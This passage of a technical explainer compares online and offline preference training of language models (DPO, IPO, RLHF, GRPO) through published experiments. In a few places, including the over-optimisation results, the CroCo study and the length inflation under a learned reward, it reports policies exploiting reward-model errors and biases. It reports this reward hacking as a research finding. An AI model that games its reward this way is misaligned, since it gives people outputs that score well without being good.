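$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The first response then becomes $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the second, which gives it a probability of 88%.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reverses this formula. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the policy itself can take the place of the reward model:

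$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

DPO can train on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model or any new responses. A related method, IPO, minimises the squared distance between a fixed margin $m$ and the difference between the two log ratios. Both methods also have online versions, in which the current policy generates both responses and a learned model labels which one is preferred.

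The DPO loss has a weakness that resembles extrapolation error. Suppose the reference model gives the winner and the loser a probability of 20% each. Training could raise the winner to 40% and lower the loser to 10%, or it could lower the winner to 10% and the loser to 2.5%. The loss is the same in both cases, because the winner's probability relative to the reference model is four times the loser's. But in the second case, 27.5 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared, so the dataset can't be used to judge whether they are any good.

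### Four differences from the benchmarks

The most important difference from these benchmarks is that online sampling brings no new ground-truth reward. A reward model only predicts the reward for the policy's new responses, and it learned from the same comparisons that an offline method would use. Swamy and colleagues formalize this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that sampling from the policy can't add information about people's preferences, and that some can be lost when the comparisons are passed through a reward model.

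This removes one source of the online advantage, new information about the environment, but only weakens the other, self-correction. When the policy drifts towards a bad response, sampling that response reveals the mistake if the reward model gives it a low score. If the score is high, more sampling makes the problem worse, much as a policy can exploit the errors of a fixed world model. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) adds that online preference training can expose ranking mistakes that fixed comparisons hide, but only among the responses the model produces.

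Most of these methods also treat a complete response as one action. The response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so the long chains of unfamiliar states found in robot tasks mostly disappear. But a model still writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an early mistake leads to text unlike the training data. The usual argument for interaction is that it teaches a learner to recover from mistakes. Swamy and colleagues point out that this doesn't obviously apply to a model that can't delete what it has written. A model that reasons at length can, however, correct itself later in the text.

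Treating the whole response as one action does not solve the problem of actions missing from the dataset. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Any dataset contains almost none of them, so the result depends heavily on how the network generalises from the few it contains.

Another difference is that DPO and IPO don't bootstrap. Their targets come from recorded preferences, so they can't produce the runaway value estimates seen on HalfCheetah. But they can still generalise wrongly from narrow data, which ruined play on Atari even without bootstrapping.

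The reference model limits how far training can move the policy, somewhat as the imitation term does in TD3+BC, and this should make the problem less severe. The protection is weaker offline because DPO compares the policy with the reference only on recorded responses, whereas an online method can measure the KL penalty on responses the policy currently generates. In the example above, DPO did nothing to control where the 27.5 points went. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that offline preference methods need better coverage than online ones for this reason.

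### A comparison with a simulated judge

Tang and colleagues explain why earlier results don't settle whether online learning's advantage carries over to RLHF. If the quality of the reward signal is what limits RLHF, an online learner with a learned reward might have little or no advantage over an offline one. In 2024 they tested this on four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena.

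Human judges are too slow to score thousands of policies, so the researchers trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original comparisons and treated its preferences as ground truth. They used it to relabel the data, then trained the offline learner directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online learner, they trained a smaller preference model, with 770 million parameters, on the same pairs and used it to evaluate the policy's new responses. Neither learner had access to the golden model during training.

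Both learners used the IPO loss and started from the same SFT model. At the end, the golden model compared their responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent trained online with the golden model as its judge. The researchers plotted each learner's win rate against its KL divergence from the SFT model, because a policy that has moved further has had more chance both to improve and to exploit errors.

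Every curve rose and then fell. During the fall, known as over-optimisation, the policy keeps improving on the proxy while the golden model rates its responses lower. At the same KL divergence, the online policy generally had the higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The differences were larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. The offline learner's learning rate, penalty strength and training length were chosen by search, while the online learner used one fixed configuration, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap.

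Online training therefore helped even though it added no new true preferences. To find out why, the researchers saved every pair that the online policy had generated, with its label. An offline learner that starts from the same model and trains on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run. In a test inspired by the active and passive Atari agents, the researchers then shuffled the pairs. Offline training on the shuffled dataset, which has exactly the same coverage, mostly failed to close the gap. The offline learner came close only on the Chatbot Arena data.

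Shuffling the data slightly did not hurt performance, which fell substantially only when the order became more random. The policy apparently needs data close to its current behaviour, but not necessarily from its latest version.

Training on better responses didn't help either. When both responses in each pair came from the finished online policy, the offline learner barely improved on the SFT model, similar to DDPG's failure on expert data. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, probably because they resembled what the learner would write at the start of training.

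The researchers also tested whether offline policies write worse responses because they are worse at telling good responses from bad ones. To use each policy as a classifier, the researchers checked which of two responses it had made more likely relative to the SFT model. Offline policies reached 60–70% accuracy on the relabelled comparisons. Online policies scored below 50% but wrote better responses. Among offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate.

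The recorded winning responses became less likely during training, most steeply for the offline learners, which suggests what went wrong. The policy learned to rank the pair correctly by making the winner unlikely and the loser even less likely, as in the 10% and 2.5% example. An online learner can't do this for long without getting feedback on the result, because the responses that gain probability are the ones it will generate next.

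To check whether the loss caused the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues trained models to imitate the better response in each pair. The gap remained on most datasets, but training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. Coverage therefore explains much more when the loss doesn't lower the probability of responses. This suggests that the order of the data matters partly because losses such as IPO move probability to responses that aren't in the dataset.

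Larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online learning and shuffled online data on two of three tasks. The gap between online and ordinary offline learning narrowed more slowly. These models are all small and old by current standards, and the golden model is more consistent than a group of people would be. The experiment still directly tests the question that benchmarks with ground-truth reward leave open.

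### Why samples without new information might help

Swamy and colleagues first proved that there should be no gap between online and offline training. Any policy implies a reward function through its log probabilities. If the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy, fitting it finds the one that best explains the comparisons, and optimising a policy against that function recovers the corresponding policy. Offline training finds the same policy directly. The proof assumes perfect optimisation, and the version with a reference model also assumes that the policy network can represent the best possible solutions.

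Their experiments came close to these conditions but still found a gap. They trained Pythia language models to summarise online posts. Both methods used the same starting model, comparisons and DPO loss. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new pair. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to one written by a person.

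| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Offline DPO and online DPO from the SFT model used the same number of training updates, so extra training doesn't explain online DPO's lead of about six points. Online DPO gained this lead with only one round of sampling from the starting policy, rather than fresh samples after every update.

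The researchers then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that the benefit of extra samples isn't merely easier optimisation. Online DPO still improved on offline DPO when all the comparisons came from the SFT model, so reward models don't do better only because they can learn from more varied comparisons. Stronger regularisation to the reference model can't fully explain the advantage either, because both methods used the same regulariser.

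They favour the explanation that judging is easier than writing. In a maze, a few successful and failed routes are enough to learn that reaching the goal is good and hitting a wall is bad, but learning the best policy directly requires examples that show which way to turn at every junction. If a good summary is similarly easier to recognise than to write, a reward model will learn more from a limited set of comparisons than a policy will. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO must search among all policies.

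Several results from language models are consistent with the benchmark findings. Reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than policies trained on the same data. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that separate preference models classify newly generated responses more accurately than the preference model implicit in a DPO policy. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

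Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage should vanish when writing a summary is hardly more complex than judging one. This is the case for two-word summaries, and online DPO raised the win rate on them only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another test, the reward was the overlap with a hidden reference summary, so a perfect judge would have to know the reference and could write it out. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354.

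These tests support the explanation but don't rule out others. The coverage explanation also predicts the result for two-word summaries, because they leave far fewer unrecorded responses for probability to shift to. A reward model can't learn much about hidden reference texts, and any theory predicts that online training with a poor reward model won't help. The test with more prompts changed the number of samples the learner had but not their source.

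The information argument has a similar limit. It shows that new samples add no knowledge about people's preferences, but not that a network has already learned everything it can from the old ones. On Atari, two networks were trained on identical data, and only one learned to play. New samples may still help by showing where the current policy has generalised wrongly.

### When the result depends on which model is too weak

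Shi and colleagues study what happens when a network can't represent what it needs to learn. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the best policy | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy network can't | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

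When the policy network can't represent the best policy but the reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF learns that reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, and the policy that fits people's choices most closely doesn't always have the highest reward. When only the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimises the wrong reward, while DPO can still recover the best policy from the comparisons.

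In the bottom-right case, RLHF and offline DPO tie if the two networks can represent the same rewards, but online DPO can beat both. Unlike in the summarisation experiments, online DPO in this analysis receives new ground truth, because its labels for new pairs follow people's true preferences. RLHF also samples new responses online, but it scores them with a learned reward instead of collecting new judgements, and in this case it gains nothing over offline DPO.

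With limited data, a reward model may be easier to learn than a policy. Suppose that people's preferences depend on only $k$ of a response's $d$ features. In a simple two-token task, Shi and colleagues prove that a reward model designed to use few features can reach a squared error of roughly $k\log d/n$ after $n$ comparisons, while DPO's error remains at least on the order of $d/n$. With 10,000 features of which 100 matter, the first quantity is about 11 times smaller, ignoring constants. DPO does worse because the probability it learns for the first token has to account for all the responses that could follow. That probability mixes the true reward with the reference model's probabilities, so it no longer depends on just a few features.

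The researchers tested the theory with GPT-2 models, using a small harmlessness model to provide the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but worse when they trained only a small part of the reward model. These results agree with the table, but both methods sampled online, so the experiment can't show how much interaction helped. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model learned preferences better than DPO, especially when data were scarce.

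A weak reward model can even reverse the usual advantage of online training. *CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, used the same external reward model for online and offline DPO. The offline run rose about 0.6 above its baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while the online run remained within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the online policy finds and exploits the reward model's biases. The offline learner used the reward model only once, to label a fixed dataset, so it couldn't search for responses that the model overrates. Similarly, the offline agents that did well on Hopper with wrong rewards couldn't pursue those rewards very far because they couldn't act in the environment.

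### Tasks with checkable answers

Some language tasks have ground-truth reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed checker replaces the reward model. The checker might run a program's tests, compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or check a formal proof. If the benchmark uses the same check, training is similar to training on an Atari game, because each new attempt receives a true reward.

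Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for these tasks, samples a group of responses to one problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If two of eight answers are correct and correct answers earn 1 point, each correct answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

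Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared training Llama 3.1 8B with and without new responses. An automatic answer checker scored its responses to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored its responses to ordinary user requests. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses before training began. In online DPO, the latest model wrote new ones at every step. In the semi-online versions, the model that wrote the responses was updated only once every $s$ steps.

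The first three columns show accuracy on mathematics tests. The last two are scores on tests of chat responses, with GPT-4 models as judges.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
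| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO on Math500 and NuminaMath. The AMC23 scores have standard errors of about five points, so they are weak evidence. The offline data was generated by the same model at the start of training and had correct labels, so the main remaining difference was the age of the responses. But on mathematics, responses up to 100 updates old worked as well as fresh ones, which agrees with the finding that light shuffling does no harm.

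Offline DPO lagged online DPO by a similar margin whether the reward was ground-truth or learned. It achieved 56% of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and 44% on NuminaMath, where the reward was ground-truth, and 46% on each of the chat tests, where the reward was learned. If new true rewards were the main benefit of interaction, offline DPO should have fallen further behind in mathematics than in chat. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on the policy's recent responses, regardless of how they are scored. The conclusion is tentative because the tests differ and use different scales, and all the results come from one starting model.

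Training on the learned reward still caused problems that the chat scores don't measure. Training on chat alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Responses also grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to correct for length when they chose which version of the model to keep.

### How old the responses can be

Writing responses takes up much of the computing time in this kind of training, so developers want to reuse them. But when *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) increased the number of updates per batch of responses from 4 to 16, average accuracy fell for every algorithm tested. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that much older responses remain useful if the algorithm handles the instability they cause, and that final performance can stay the same or improve.

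Importance sampling is the usual correction for old data, but its weights can become extreme over a long response. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the weight of the whole response is about 21,000. Algorithms therefore limit the weights, which reduces noise but makes the correction inexact.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, avoid these weights. Their method, GGPO, relies on a property of the best policy for the KL objective. The quantity

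$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

is the same for every response to a prompt under that policy. Training can therefore reduce the differences in this quantity between responses, no matter which policy wrote them. When Zhang and Zhang increased the number of updates per collection of responses from 8 to 128, accuracy fell with GRPO but held steady with GGPO. GGPO also beat GRPO on a fixed offline dataset. As in the experiments with DDPG and TD3, part of the apparent cost of old data belonged to the algorithm.

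Another of their results shows that a fixed reference model can limit how much a policy improves. GGPO averaged 46.58 on five mathematics benchmarks when the reference model was regularly replaced by the current policy, but only 32.96 when it stayed fixed. Each replacement lets the policy move further. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, one round of training makes the better response 7.4 times as likely as the other, and three rounds with a new reference each time make it about 400 times as likely.

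Offline training on checkable tasks can also work well in absolute terms. In *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) started with a 32-billion-parameter model that already scored 85.7% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 84.2% on the 2025 AIME. The model wrote eight answers to each of 6,068 hard problems, and another language model compared them with the known solutions. After training on a fixed selection of 30,215 of these answers, the original model scored 90.9% on the 2024 exam and 85.6% on the 2025 exam.

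Each exam has 30 problems, so the second gain is less than half a problem. Lu and colleagues argue that offline training is more stable and efficient than online training, but they didn't train the same model online for comparison. They also accept that the best answers in the dataset generally limit what an offline learner can achieve.

Problems that the model almost never solves illustrate this limit. If it has a 2% chance of solving a problem, it has only a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Lu and colleagues discarded problems with no correct answers, because the model can't learn from them what to do differently. An online learner can return to them later. If training on other problems has raised its chance to 20%, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight new attempts, and the checker will recognise the correct answer. A reward model might not,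 particularly if the solution is unlike anything in its training data.

### What the two standard citations can support

The papers by Fujimoto and colleagues and by Levine and colleagues are good sources for a general warning about learning from fixed data. Lu and colleagues cite Levine and colleagues for the danger of the policy moving away from the one that produced the data, but argue that this danger is smaller for a language model that is already strong and changes little in training.

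The two works are not evidence that online RLHF produces better responses than offline preference training. Neither tested this, and the failures they describe come mainly from Q-learning targets, which DPO and IPO don't use. Their explanation of how online interaction corrects those failures also assumes that the agent can observe the real consequences of its actions. Tang and colleagues cite both works to show how ordinary reinforcement learning differs from RLHF, so quoting Tang and colleagues' sentence about a "clear advantage" as a finding about language models would contradict their point.

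Tasks with checkable answers are closer to the setting of the two works, since the online learner again receives true rewards. Even there, the comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues is better evidence, because it measured the gap between online and offline learning with the algorithms that people use. For learned rewards, the experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues are the appropriate sources. A careful citation would also include the reward model used, because *CroCo* found the opposite result with a different one.
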